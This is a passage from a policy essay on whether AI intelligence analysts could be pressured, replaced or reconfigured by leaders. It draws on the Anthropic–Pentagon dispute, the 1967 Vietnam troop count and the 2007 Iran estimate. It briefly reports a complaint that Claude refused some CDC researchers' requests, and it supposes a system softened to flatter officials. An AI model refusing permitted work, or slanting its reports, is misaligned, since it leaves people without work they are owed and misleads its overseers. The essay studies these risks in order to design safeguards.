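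On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Anthropic.

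### The replacements

The Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI during its dispute with Anthropic, according to MyJoyOnline. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It had said the same day that it shared Anthropic's red lines, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

OpenAI now says that its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon dropped one supplier over limits that its replacement also claims to have. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. The two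 companies' limits may differ in wording, in who interprets them or in what happens if the military breaks them.

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk received the same statement and reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael said more narrowly that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, according to a second-hand account in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open whether the Pentagon still used Claude for something else.

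Other parts of the government can still buy from the company. On 1 December 2026, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* reported that Anthropic had made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to vetted public-sector teams on Amazon's government cloud.

### A dispute about use

The dispute concerned limits on what the military could do with Claude, so it is not a precedent for replacing an honest analyst because of its conclusions. Nobody has shown that Claude gave officials analysis they disliked, or that they dropped it for that reason. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded Anthropic's evidence that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

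The government did complain that Claude had declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as evidence that Claude might refuse to cooperate in a military operation. Lin gave the incident less weight because the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An analyst that truthfully reports "probably pesticide" hasn't refused anything, and the prime minister can still order the strike.

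But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply beyond this dispute. According to Mondaq, the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivering it. Michael's memo recommending the designation also warned of "hidden biases". A future official might describe a series of unwelcome estimates as a hidden bias and use the same law against the supplier. No court has ruled on such a case, and the official would have to persuade judges that an honest estimate is something like sabotage or an unwanted function.

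The prime minister probably wouldn't need the law, because he could let the contract expire without giving a reason. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but even she wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling protects a company from a government-wide ban and from pressure on its other customers, but doesn't oblige a government to keep using a system.

The dispute may also influence companies that had no part in it. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the Washington law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. Other companies might therefore try to avoid AI conclusions that displease the government, as well as restrictions that do, though there is no evidence yet that any has done so.

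### What it costs to change supplier

Governments can switch off a chatbot quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Installing a different model should also be quick where staff only type questions into a window. Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace the old one instead of updating it like ordinary software, so an agency has to swap models even when it stays with the same supplier.

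Security approval takes much longer. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects. A company needs that clearance only once, so a supplier that already has it can start far sooner than a newcomer. Cloud providers and the Pentagon still test each new Claude model before anyone can use it in operations.

Then engineers have to rebuild the connections between the model and other software. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the platform the military uses to organize intelligence and other data. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official who also worked on the cadet experiment,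 told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

Accounts conflict on how far the department had moved its classified work off Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's claim on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of that work and had finished moving Maven months earlier. But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for intelligence gathering and analysis in the last days before the October announcement, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources may have been describing different parts of a large organization.

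Staff also have to learn the new system. One defence official told Vincent that he had required his team to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, because using AI is "a different skill". People who have learned how one model expresses uncertainty may misread another. A reader used to a system that wrote "probably" for anything above 60% could easily underestimate the likelihood if the new one uses the word only above 80%. None of these accounts covers how long such retraining takes.

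The Pentagon took just over seven months to make the whole change, from 27 February to 5 October. It had the president's backing, but a war made officials reluctant to disrupt anything. A smaller government with one contract and fewer connected systems might need only weeks.

Such a delay gives an honest analyst some protection, but only for urgent decisions. If the prime minister must decide about the factory this month, a replacement that takes seven months will come too late, and he will have to overrule the system he has. Over a four-year term, though, he would have the new supplier for 41 of the 48 months.

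### Replacing people compared with replacing models

A government can dismiss an intelligence chief and have a deputy in charge by the next morning, but replacing the specialists who write the estimates is much harder. Recruits need security clearances, which can take months, and an analyst may need years to learn a country's language and politics. A new chief therefore inherits most of the old analysts, who will often report the same conclusions as before unless they are afraid to.

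A government can change all its new AI-written reports at once by replacing the model, and it can test possible replacements first. An official could ask each candidate 50 old questions, including the one about the factory, and choose the system whose answers he likes best. He would have trouble doing this with human applicants, who may guess what he wants and would need weeks to write 50 estimates.

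Contracts with several suppliers remove most of the remaining difficulty of replacing one. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, the military would have been stuck with it. A department that already has three approved systems can move work between them without waiting for clearances, and its staff will know how to use all three.

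| | Human specialists | The only approved AI supplier | One of several approved AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending reliance on the source | A day to dismiss a chief, much longer for a whole office | Days for a chatbot, about seven months across the Pentagon | Minutes for a single question |
| Security approval for a replacement | Often months for each person | 18 months for Anthropic, plus tests of each model | Already complete |
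| Learning and rebuilding | Years for knowledge of a country | New connections and staff training | Little, if staff already use the other systems |

Such contracts also weaken the protection the honest analyst got from delay, because the prime minister can send the factory question to another approved system the same afternoon. There would be no dismissal, broken contract or court case for anyone to notice.

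### Federal rules on buying truthful AI

The United States already has rules requiring truthful AI, though it adopted them for other reasons. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", meaning they give accurate answers to factual questions, put objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral. The order's only example of an ideological dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

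The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must put both conditions into their contracts for language models. They must also ask suppliers for a way for users to report bad answers and for basic documents, including the rules for acceptable use and a description of the model. Under the order, the budget office must avoid forcing companies to reveal sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

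The agency that buys a model decides whether the model complies with the rules. The rules do not create an independent body to test models or hear suppliers' appeals, though a supplier can still contest the end of a contract in the usual ways. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these conditions and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the supplier has to pay for removing the system.

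These rules could help an honest analyst. If an official asks the supplier to make the system sound more certain about the factory, the company can reply that its contract requires the system to acknowledge uncertainty, and that it might have to pay for breaching it. The documents could also help, because an auditor who can read a system's standing instructions is more likely to notice a line that favours the prime minister's view.

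Officials could also use the same rules against a truthful AI analyst. A minister who dislikes the answer "probably pesticide" can call it ideological, and he or his colleagues then judge whether it is. The CIA's retractions show how easily officials and their critics can accuse each other of bias. A supplier facing this accusation would have to weigh the cost of removal, and possibly the loss of other security contracts under Trump's memorandum of June 2026, and might decide that softening the next answer would be much cheaper.

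The order has gaps, too. The ban on partisan judgments applies to what developers deliberately build into a model, and the order exempts judgments the user asks for. A prime minister can therefore request and receive the best case for a strike without breaking any rule. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, so an intelligence agency might be able to buy an analyst without either condition.

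Contract rules that require truthful answers are most useful when people can soon check those answers, as they can with an estimate of a wheat harvest. If the question is about a secret factory, whoever enforces the contract has to rely on their own opinion of what is true.

### Analysis from outside the agencies

Leaders can also do without the agencies' systems. Companies sell satellite images sharp enough to show individual vehicles, and newspapers printed such images of Russian forces before the invasion of Ukraine. Consultancies sell political forecasts, and AI systems sold to the public can summarize both.

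Officials already use outside systems when these work better than the government's own. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer, using a personal subscription, achieved as much as four hours on government systems. At the time, the Pentagon was removing models made by Anthropic, Claude's developer. The official was describing productivity and did not say what the work was. But a leader's aide could just as easily use a private subscription to ask about the factory, if he left out the secret evidence.

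Outside analysis can only partly replace the intelligence agencies, because it lacks secret evidence such as intercepted calls. An outside AI system given only a commercial image of a factory's tanks and pipes might honestly report that the factory could make nerve agent, because many chemical plants could. A prime minister could then quote that report against his own agency, which knows more.

Most of the agencies' rules also do not apply to outside analysis. The directive that requires American intelligence analysts to state their uncertainty and record dissent does not cover a consultant's briefing or a chatbot's answers to an aide. Commercial sources are not always independent of governments. In March 2025, for example, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing through a government programme.

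The prime minister's critics can buy the same images and subscriptions. If he tells parliament that the factory makes nerve agent, an opposition party can hire its own analysts to look for the storage tanks and security fences that such a plant would probably need. They may find nothing conclusive, but he would no longer be the only one choosing which analysis parliament hears.

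## What an ignored assessment can still do

The prime minister may ignore the report on the factory, but other people can act on it. A member of parliament who reads it can vote against the strike, and an ally can refuse the use of its airfields. If nobody else sees it until after the strike, an inquiry can still find it and ask why he overruled his analyst.

American intelligence estimates have affected events in some of these ways. But a leader who expects others to see an assessment has more reason to interfere with it.

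### Legislators, officials, courts and the public

In 1969 the Nixon administration argued for a missile defence system by claiming that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy America's land-based nuclear missiles in a first strike. CIA analysts doubted this. Richard Helms, the agency's director, briefed senators in private, and Senator J. William Fulbright then complained in a hearing that Helms's account did not sound like what Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had been saying. The intelligence historian Warner (2019) explains in *Politicization and Advantage* that Laird could not refute Fulbright's complaint without declassifying the estimate and exposing secret sources.

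Officials who carry out a policy may also want analysis that their president would rather not hear. In April 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who no longer trusted the military's count of enemy forces in Vietnam, asked the CIA for its own. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council's finding on Tren de Aragua weakened the Trump administration's case in court.

An official assessment can influence the public even when it contains nothing new. In 2006 newspapers reported a leaked estimate that the war in Iraq was helping terrorists recruit. Rovner points out that others had been making this argument for months. It became front-page news because the intelligence agencies now agreed with it, and Democrats used it against the administration.

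### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress feared that President George W. Bush was preparing for war with Iran, and Congress passed a law requiring a new estimate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), the law also called for an unclassified summary, unless it would endanger secret sources.

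By June 2007 the analysts had a draft that largely repeated the 2005 view. Then they received new intelligence and spent months checking it, partly because they worried that Iran had planted it. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013) describes a final version of 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, questioned the two officials in charge for several afternoons and told them to prove their conclusion.

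The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) opens with a high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. The same sentence adds that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing such weapons. A footnote limits "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret uranium work, so the term excludes Iran's open enrichment of uranium for what it called civil purposes.

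The other judgments were less reassuring. The council had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. It also thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015.

### Why Bush published the key judgments

On 27 November 2007 the agency heads approved the estimate and decided not to publish any of it. Six days later the White House released the key judgments.

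Bush wrote in his memoir that he disliked the idea but wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts." Vice President Cheney explained that "everything leaks." Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, also worried about Congress. The 2005 finding was already public, so members who received the new estimate would notice the change and accuse the administration of hiding it. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, also thought the United States had some duty to tell other governments that its assessment had changed, because it had used its assessments for years to persuade them to act against Iran.

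Hadley told Treverton that he could not rewrite the judgments for the public either, because Congress would compare the two versions. The copies in Congress therefore helped force publication and protected the wording.

### What the Iran estimate changed

Bush doubted the estimate and wondered whether the agencies had underestimated the threat because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq. He nevertheless wrote that it "had a big impact—and not a good one," because European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions faded. Yet the National Intelligence Council believed that Iran had halted the programme mainly because of international pressure, which suggested that sanctions were worth supporting. The UN Security Council still adopted further sanctions in March 2008, so the estimate may have delayed or weakened them but did not prevent them.

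The estimate's effect on Bush's military options is harder to establish. He had told the Pentagon to study what a strike would require, according to *George Bush's memoirs reveal how he considered attacks on Iran and Syria* (2010). Goodman and Bowen judged in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) that the estimate had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010), an opinion piece hostile to Bush, treats his memoir as proof that the estimate stopped a move toward war.

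But studying a strike does not show that Bush had decided on one, and the Iran Times quotes him as calling military action "my last resort." American forces were also fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he had little more than a year left in office. Any of these could have kept him from attacking Iran even without the estimate.

The estimate clearly changed the public argument and probably made sanctions harder to negotiate for a while. It must also have made a strike harder to justify, but there is no good evidence that Bush would have ordered one without the estimate.

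### The trouble with the first sentence

Much of the criticism concerned the opening words. Reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a great victory. The footnote and the second half of the sentence got little attention. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the UN, asked why the halt came first if it wasn't the most important point in the estimate.

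Treverton thinks Bolton's criticism was overheated but not wrong. The agencies had put the halt first because it was the biggest change, and their new analytic standards required them to draw attention to changed judgments. But policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about Iran's nuclear work as a whole. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium, and Iran was still enriching uranium. The agencies never plainly stated in the key judgments that enrichment would determine how soon Iran could have a weapon.

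Other critics attacked the reasoning. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that Iran had stopped because American troops had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, complained that the published summary left out the evidence, so outsiders could not check it. The finding held up well, and intelligence chiefs were still repeating its main conclusions in 2012.

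The analysts were careful and seem to have been right, but many readers still got the wrong idea. A truthful AI analyst following the same rule about changed judgments would probably have opened with the same sentence. Treverton advises analysts to write key judgments on the assumption that the public will read them.

### Why public commitments lead to pressure on analysts

Rovner set out to explain why leaders sometimes press analysts to change assessments they could ignore. In his "oversell model", politicization becomes likely when a leader has publicly committed to a policy and faces opposition from at least one group that could hurt him. Rovner calls such a group a critical constituency. It might be the voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or single-issue campaigners.

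To win over these groups, the leader exaggerates how certain his case is and how widely his own experts support it. Intelligence agencies are especially useful to him because people assume they know secrets and have no political stake. If they openly disagree, he can overrule them and look irrational, or change course and look weak. He can avoid both by getting them to agree. But a leader with no serious opponents can leave the assessment unread.

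The model also predicts that he will apply pressure through direct demands when commitments are firm and opposition is fierce, and through hints when they are weaker.

The 1969 missile dispute shows that one disclosure can both help a leader's opponents and harm the analysts. Fulbright used the CIA's doubts against the administration. According to Rovner, Nixon's officials paid little attention to those doubts until newspapers reported the disagreement, then pressed the agency to change its estimate as opposition in Congress grew.

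### The count of enemy troops in Vietnam, 1967

By 1967 Lyndon Johnson had staked his Vietnam policy on wearing the enemy down. His officials told the public that the war was nearing a "crossover point", after which the communists would lose fighters faster than they could replace them. To show this, they needed a count of the enemy's forces.

The American military command in Saigon counted just under 300,000 enemy fighters. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that the real total might be twice as large. Much of the difference came from part-time village militia. The military argued that lightly armed villagers, including women, children and old men, did not belong in a count of soldiers. Adams estimated that part-time fighters laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties.

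In August the two sides seemed ready to accept an estimate that listed the soldiers and the others separately. The total would have been 431,000 on the military's figures and 491,000 on the CIA's. But General Creighton Abrams objected in a cable that the command had been "projecting an image of success," and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number whatever the explanation. At a conference in Saigon in September, the military's representatives refused any total above 300,000. George Carver, who led the CIA's side, reported that they were obviously under orders. He gave way a few days later, after a cable from Helms, who wanted the dispute over.

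The final estimate, in November, put enemy strength at between 223,000 and 248,000 and recorded no dissent from the CIA. It gave no figure for the militia but counted militia deaths among the enemy's losses, which made the communists look closer to collapse than they were by either side's figures. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, then used the estimate on television as evidence that his side was winning.

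Johnson had responded very differently in 1964, when he ignored the CIA's doubts about the domino theory. Few Americans were following Vietnam closely then, and he had not yet committed himself to a large war. By 1967 he faced an antiwar movement, a restless Congress and a divided party.

The political scientist James Wirtz disputes this account. He argues that the CIA's methods were poor, that its figures were largely wrong and that counting enemy troops should have been left to the military. He also thinks that a White House determined to bend the estimate would not have allowed months of conferences. Rovner replies that the administration could have accepted the August compromise if all it wanted was a better estimate, and that the CIA would normally have recorded such a serious disagreement in a footnote.

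His evidence of pressure is good. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told a CIA official who questioned the numbers, "I'm sorry you won't support your president." There is no evidence that Johnson himself told anyone to change the numbers, though he did ask Helms, just before the Saigon conference, for a list of what the United States had achieved in Vietnam.

### How well the evidence supports the model

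Rovner tested his model by comparing Johnson in 1964 with Johnson in 1967, Nixon with Gerald Ford on Soviet weapons, and the American government with the British one before the Iraq war. He found that in each case of politicization, the leader had made a public commitment and faced serious opposition.

The comparison between 1964 and 1967 is especially useful because the president and the agencies were largely the same. But the war had become much larger by 1967, so it is hard to separate the effect of Johnson's commitment from that of the opposition or the rising casualties. Most of the cases are famous examples of politicization, so they cannot show how often a committed leader with strong opponents leaves his analysts alone.

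The model only partly explains Team B. Ford faced a challenge from Ronald Reagan and had publicly taken a harder line on Moscow, so under the model he should have pressed the CIA directly. Instead he let outside critics compete with it. Rovner thinks Ford held back because he privately hoped to return to détente after the election, but the model includes only a leader's public commitments.

The Iran estimate also seems to fit badly. Bush had campaigned publicly against Iran's nuclear work and faced a hostile Congress, yet Treverton describes no attempt by the White House to change the finding. The failure over Iraq may have made interference too dangerous. Weeks before the estimate was final, some people in Congress had also heard that the agencies might change their view, and they would have been suspicious if the change had disappeared. In 1967, by contrast, the CIA and the military settled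 their dispute in private. Perhaps an assessment is safest when outsiders learn its conclusion before anyone can alter it, but two cases are not enough to establish this.

Joe Kent's 2025 attempt to have analysts rewrite the Tren de Aragua assessment fits the model better, because the administration had already made its claim about the gang in public and was defending it in court.

Rovner concludes that governments should keep estimates secret so that leaders have less reason to tamper with them. In his FPRI essay, he notes that publication also discourages correction. American and British agencies did not seriously reconsider their published views on Iraq's weapons, even when inspectors sent back new evidence, because doing so would have meant admitting a mistake in public. Zenko takes the opposite view in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. In 2006 he urged Bush to publish the main findings on Iran,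 along with any dissents, because officials had already selectively leaked parts of the story.

### When a record stops a strike, and when it stops the question

A record can change a decision even if the leader never changes his mind. In the earlier calculation, the prime minister who had promised the strike put the chance of nerve agent at only 27% after an honest report. He still bombed, because he expected a loss of 73 from bombing and 77 from breaking his promise.

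Now suppose the report goes into a permanent record. If he bombs a pesticide plant against his analyst's advice and parliament finds out, he loses a further 20 (an invented number, like the others). If he thinks there is an even chance that parliament will see the report, his expected loss from bombing rises to 80, and he calls off the strike. If secrecy reduces that chance to one in five, his expected loss rises only to 76, and he bombs.

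He can also avoid the record by not asking. Before any report, he is 60% sure and expects a loss of 40 from bombing. If he asks, there is a 44% chance that the analyst will report pesticide and he will have to break his promise. His average loss if he asks is 42, slightly more than if he bombs without asking, so he doesn't ask. If he did, the record would make him follow the analyst, and the average harm to the country would fall from 40 to 20.

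The leader would ask his analyst if not knowing also hurt him. Asking would be the better choice, for example, if he were certain to lose more than 5 by bombing a pesticide plant without consulting the analyst. Someone else could also ask. Congress had required an estimate on Iran, though Treverton thinks the Bush administration might have preferred not to have one.

### Logs and reruns of an AI analyst

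All of these cases involved human analysts, so what follows about AI is inference. An AI analyst could keep a dated log of every question, document, instruction and answer. An inquiry could then see that the prime minister asked about the factory six times and took the last answer to his cabinet. Historians of the 1967 dispute have had to rely on cables, memoirs and interviews, and they still disagree about whether anyone corrupted the estimate.

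An overseer could also ask the system the same question again with the same evidence. If the system's instructions mentioned the promised strike, she could remove that line and see whether the answer changed. She would need to run both versions several times, because an AI system can give different answers to the same question. A human analyst can't repeat his work this way, since he remembers what he wrote and may know what happened next.

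If an AI system had counted the enemy in 1967, an auditor could have run it with and without the ceiling of 300,000. Comparing the two counts would have shown the effect of the ceiling, but not whether village militia belonged in the count, which depends on what the count is for. A rerun would also probably repeat any mistake caused by fabricated reports.

To rerun a question, the overseer needs the original model, instructions and documents. Suppliers retire old models, and the CIA's retractions show that an agency's archive can change. Somebody would therefore have to store copies that neither the prime minister's office nor the supplier could alter.

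The pressures in Rovner's model could still reach an AI analyst through the officials who run it. A public reputation for honesty might even increase them. The more parliament trusts the system, the more a supportive assessment helps a prime minister who needs votes, and the more he gains by having someone reconfigure the system to produce one.

The system's speed could offer some protection. The Iran estimate took about a year, but an AI analyst could report on the factory before the prime minister had promised anything. If the model is right, he would have less reason to interfere then. An overseer could also compare the early report with later versions, much as Congress could compare the 2005 and 2007 estimates.

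### Who could see the log

Most of the people who might act on an honest report would never see it. A member of parliament would need the intercepted calls to rerun the question about the factory, and newspapers can't print the log if they don't know about it. A small committee with security clearance could read both the calls and the log. Fulbright's complaint suggests that even private access can cause trouble for a government, because senators who had heard the CIA's account could challenge Laird in public without revealing the details.

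Partial access can mislead the way answer shopping does. The prime minister might publish the one report that supports him and leave the others in the log, and his opponents might publish only a report that embarrasses him.

A leader who knows that the system records everything can also ask his questions elsewhere. He might ask a trusted adviser in person, or have an aide ask a private chatbot, and the agency's log would contain no question from him about the factory.

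## What institutional backing would require

Careful record-keeping alone does not protect an honest assessment, because a prime minister can avoid his agency's log by taking his question about the factory elsewhere. The assessment also needs institutional backing, meaning rules that guarantee it will be delivered, heard, answered or protected from replacement. American law gives human analysts some of this backing. Several countries give more to the economists who forecast their budgets, and researchers have studied the results.

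### Which loss each safeguard addresses

Guaranteed delivery deals with reports that never reach the leader, like the assessments of Cambodia that Richard Helms kept from Nixon. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* requires the director to ensure that intelligence reaches the president, department heads, senior commanders and Congress. But this duty is so general that a director could probably hold back one awkward report without clearly breaching it.

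Congress wrote a stricter rule for the inspector general who oversees the intelligence agencies. According to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (IC OIG, 2026), the director has 30 days to send it to the intelligence committees and may attach comments. A similar rule could give an agency head one day to forward an estimate about the use of force, with his objections attached but the text unchanged.

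Giving a leader an intelligence assessment doesn't ensure that the leader will heed it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that President Trump reportedly received assessments of the risks before he joined Israel's war against Iran in February 2026.

A leader can read a report and then suppress it, so the report would also need to go to a second audience. Congress was that audience for the 2007 estimate on Iran. For an estimate that relies on secret sources, it might be a small committee of legislators with security clearance.

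A duty to respond requires a decision-maker who departs from an assessment to record the reasons. It is aimed at leaders who overrule their analysts without engaging with the findings. Britain has something similar for public spending. A senior civil servant who thinks a minister's plan is poor value for money can ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and Parliament's auditors then learn of it. In April 2022 the Home Office's top official told Priti Patel, the home secretary, that he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough people to justify the cost. Patel issued the direction and went ahead. The procedure put the disagreement on record but left the decision with her.

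Requiring a leader to sign a statement of his reasons might change a closer decision. In the earlier calculation, the prime minister who had promised the strike expected to lose 73 by bombing and 77 by breaking his promise. Suppose he had to sign such a statement and would lose a further 7 if the factory turned out to make pesticide. His expected loss from bombing would rise to about 78, so he would call off the strike.

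The leader could escape that duty by never asking for an assessment, as he did in the earlier example. If he also lost 7 for bombing a pesticide plant without asking, he would have no reason to avoid the question. A duty to respond should therefore cover decisions that a leader makes without an assessment.

Protection from removal addresses the dismissal of an analyst, a change of supplier, and the fear of either. When the analyst is an AI, the company that sells it has this fear, though the AI itself does not.

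A controlled procedure for changes covers both reconfiguration, in which the same supplier's system quietly begins to give milder reports, and replacement with a new supplier's system that nobody has tested for slant.

### What American law protects

Most of the legal protection for American analysts comes from the intelligence reform law of 2004. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, the director of national intelligence must make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished analysis is timely, objective and independent of political considerations. That person or office may not help produce the reports, but regularly reviews finished work and should check, for example, whether it describes the reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty properly and separates evidence from assumptions. The law also calls for alternative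 analysis, as Zulauf explains in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, which draws on his time as the intelligence community's ombudsman.

The ombudsman's post comes from another section of the 2004 law. The ombudsman can advise analysts in the director's office, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and open inquiries into alleged politicization. The CIA has its own ombudsman, who under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* investigates complaints, surveys staff every year and reports to the congressional intelligence committees. This official must also watch subjects at high risk of politicization and check that any change in the agency's conclusions comes from proper analysis. This last duty is the nearest thing in existing law to a check on an AI system whose reports suddenly become more agreeable.

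Both ombudsmen depend on the people they may have to investigate. The CIA's director appoints the agency's ombudsman from its current or former senior officers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the wider intelligence community's ombudsman heads a group on the national intelligence director's staff. Both ombudsmen can recommend a remedy but can't impose one.

An ombudsman can still bring out uncomfortable facts. Zulauf's *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence* examined the handling of foreign interference in the 2020 election. Russia analysts complained that managers were delaying or withholding their work because it was unwelcome. Some China analysts had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disliked the policies it might support. Zulauf therefore found politicization among analysts as well as their superiors. But his findings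 reached the Senate in January 2021, two months after the election.

### What the events of 2025 and 2026 suggest

The protections did not stop Tulsi Gabbard from dismissing two officials from the National Intelligence Council after its assessment of Tren de Aragua. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes the removals, revoked security clearances and reorganizations that followed Trump's return to office. It notes that no related laws had changed, which means the administration could do all this under the rules it inherited.

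Revoking an analyst's security clearance is an especially easy way around job protections, because the analyst can't do classified work without one and American courts rarely question the merits of a revocation. Curlee argues that intelligence officers are learning from the firings and revocations that they can only keep their jobs by staying silent.

The assessment fared better than the people responsible for it. Joe Kent asked for a rewrite, but the council kept its unwelcome conclusion, and the public eventually saw it. This is only one case, and the analysts' courage may explain the outcome better than the law does. Still, it suggests that American rules protect the text of an assessment better than they protect its authors. The next assessment may be less candid because its authors will know what happened to their predecessors.

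Both sides of a dispute can also cite the standards, as they did over the CIA's retracted reports. A clear standard is of limited use if the official accused of breaking it also decides whether it was broken.

### Current proposals

Congress strengthened some protections in December 2025 and weakened one. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis. For two years, five agencies must also put questions about bias and politicization to the staff who help produce reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have required sending the results to the intelligence committees, but the section that became law does not require this.

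Congress will, however, receive a yearly list of every intelligence product reported to the ombudsman. Previously it received only the number and themes of the complaints. The requirement expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The same law repealed the director's annual briefing on the reviews of analytic quality, according to the U.S. Code, so legislators may have to ask what the reviewers concluded about analysis in general.

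The 2025 law also requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems perform, and requires officials to set standards for testing models and for the secure computers on which agencies can test them before buying. It encourages contracts for products that work with one another, which helps competition but also makes an honest supplier easier to replace.

One clause in the law comes close to banning slanted systems, but it only limits how people may interpret the new testing provisions. Under the clause, those provisions do not authorize an official to tell a supplier to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The clause creates no penalty, and it does not cover an official who rewrites the system's instructions himself.

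Another bill would write the analytic standards of Directive 203 into law, so a director could no longer weaken them alone. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved it in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Agencies would have to tell the intelligence committees when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution. The committees would also receive reports on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them, but replacing one chatbot with another may not count as novel, even if the second gives very different answers. The Senate committee rejected an amendment on whistleblowers by 9 votes to 8, with all nine Republicans against it.

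In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Richard Betts suggests choosing intelligence chiefs from long-serving professionals or from the party out of power, as John F. Kennedy did when he appointed John McCone, a Republican. He also suggests fixed terms that do not end with a change of president. Fixed terms offer weak protection, because a president can still end one early. The FBI's director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Betts doubts that anyone can restore nonpartisan leadership while American politics remains so polarized.

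Other proposals would change the reports. Matthew Tompkins, an intelligence coordinator at the US energy regulator, thinks the existing standards deal well with unconscious bias but were never enough to stop deliberate political pressure. His *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* recommends publishing the evidence for every serious hypothesis, splitting large judgments into smaller ones and documenting why analysts set some evidence aside. In the factory case, separate reports might cover the chemical imports, the storage tanks and the guards. Officials would have less reason to interfere with a report about storage tanks than with one about whether to go to war.

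Tompkins also suggests that on the most sensitive subjects, analysts could publish a list of signs to watch for and leave out the conclusion. This might get the evidence past a hostile official, but it has a serious drawback. A prime minister who reads ten signs of each kind of factory can choose the ones he likes. If he reads a conclusion such as "probably pesticide", he at least learns what the evidence adds up to.

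### Budget forecasters

Governments have an incentive to be optimistic about their own finances. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, budget balances turned out worse than forecast by 0.2% of national income after one year, 0.8% after two and 1.5% after three.

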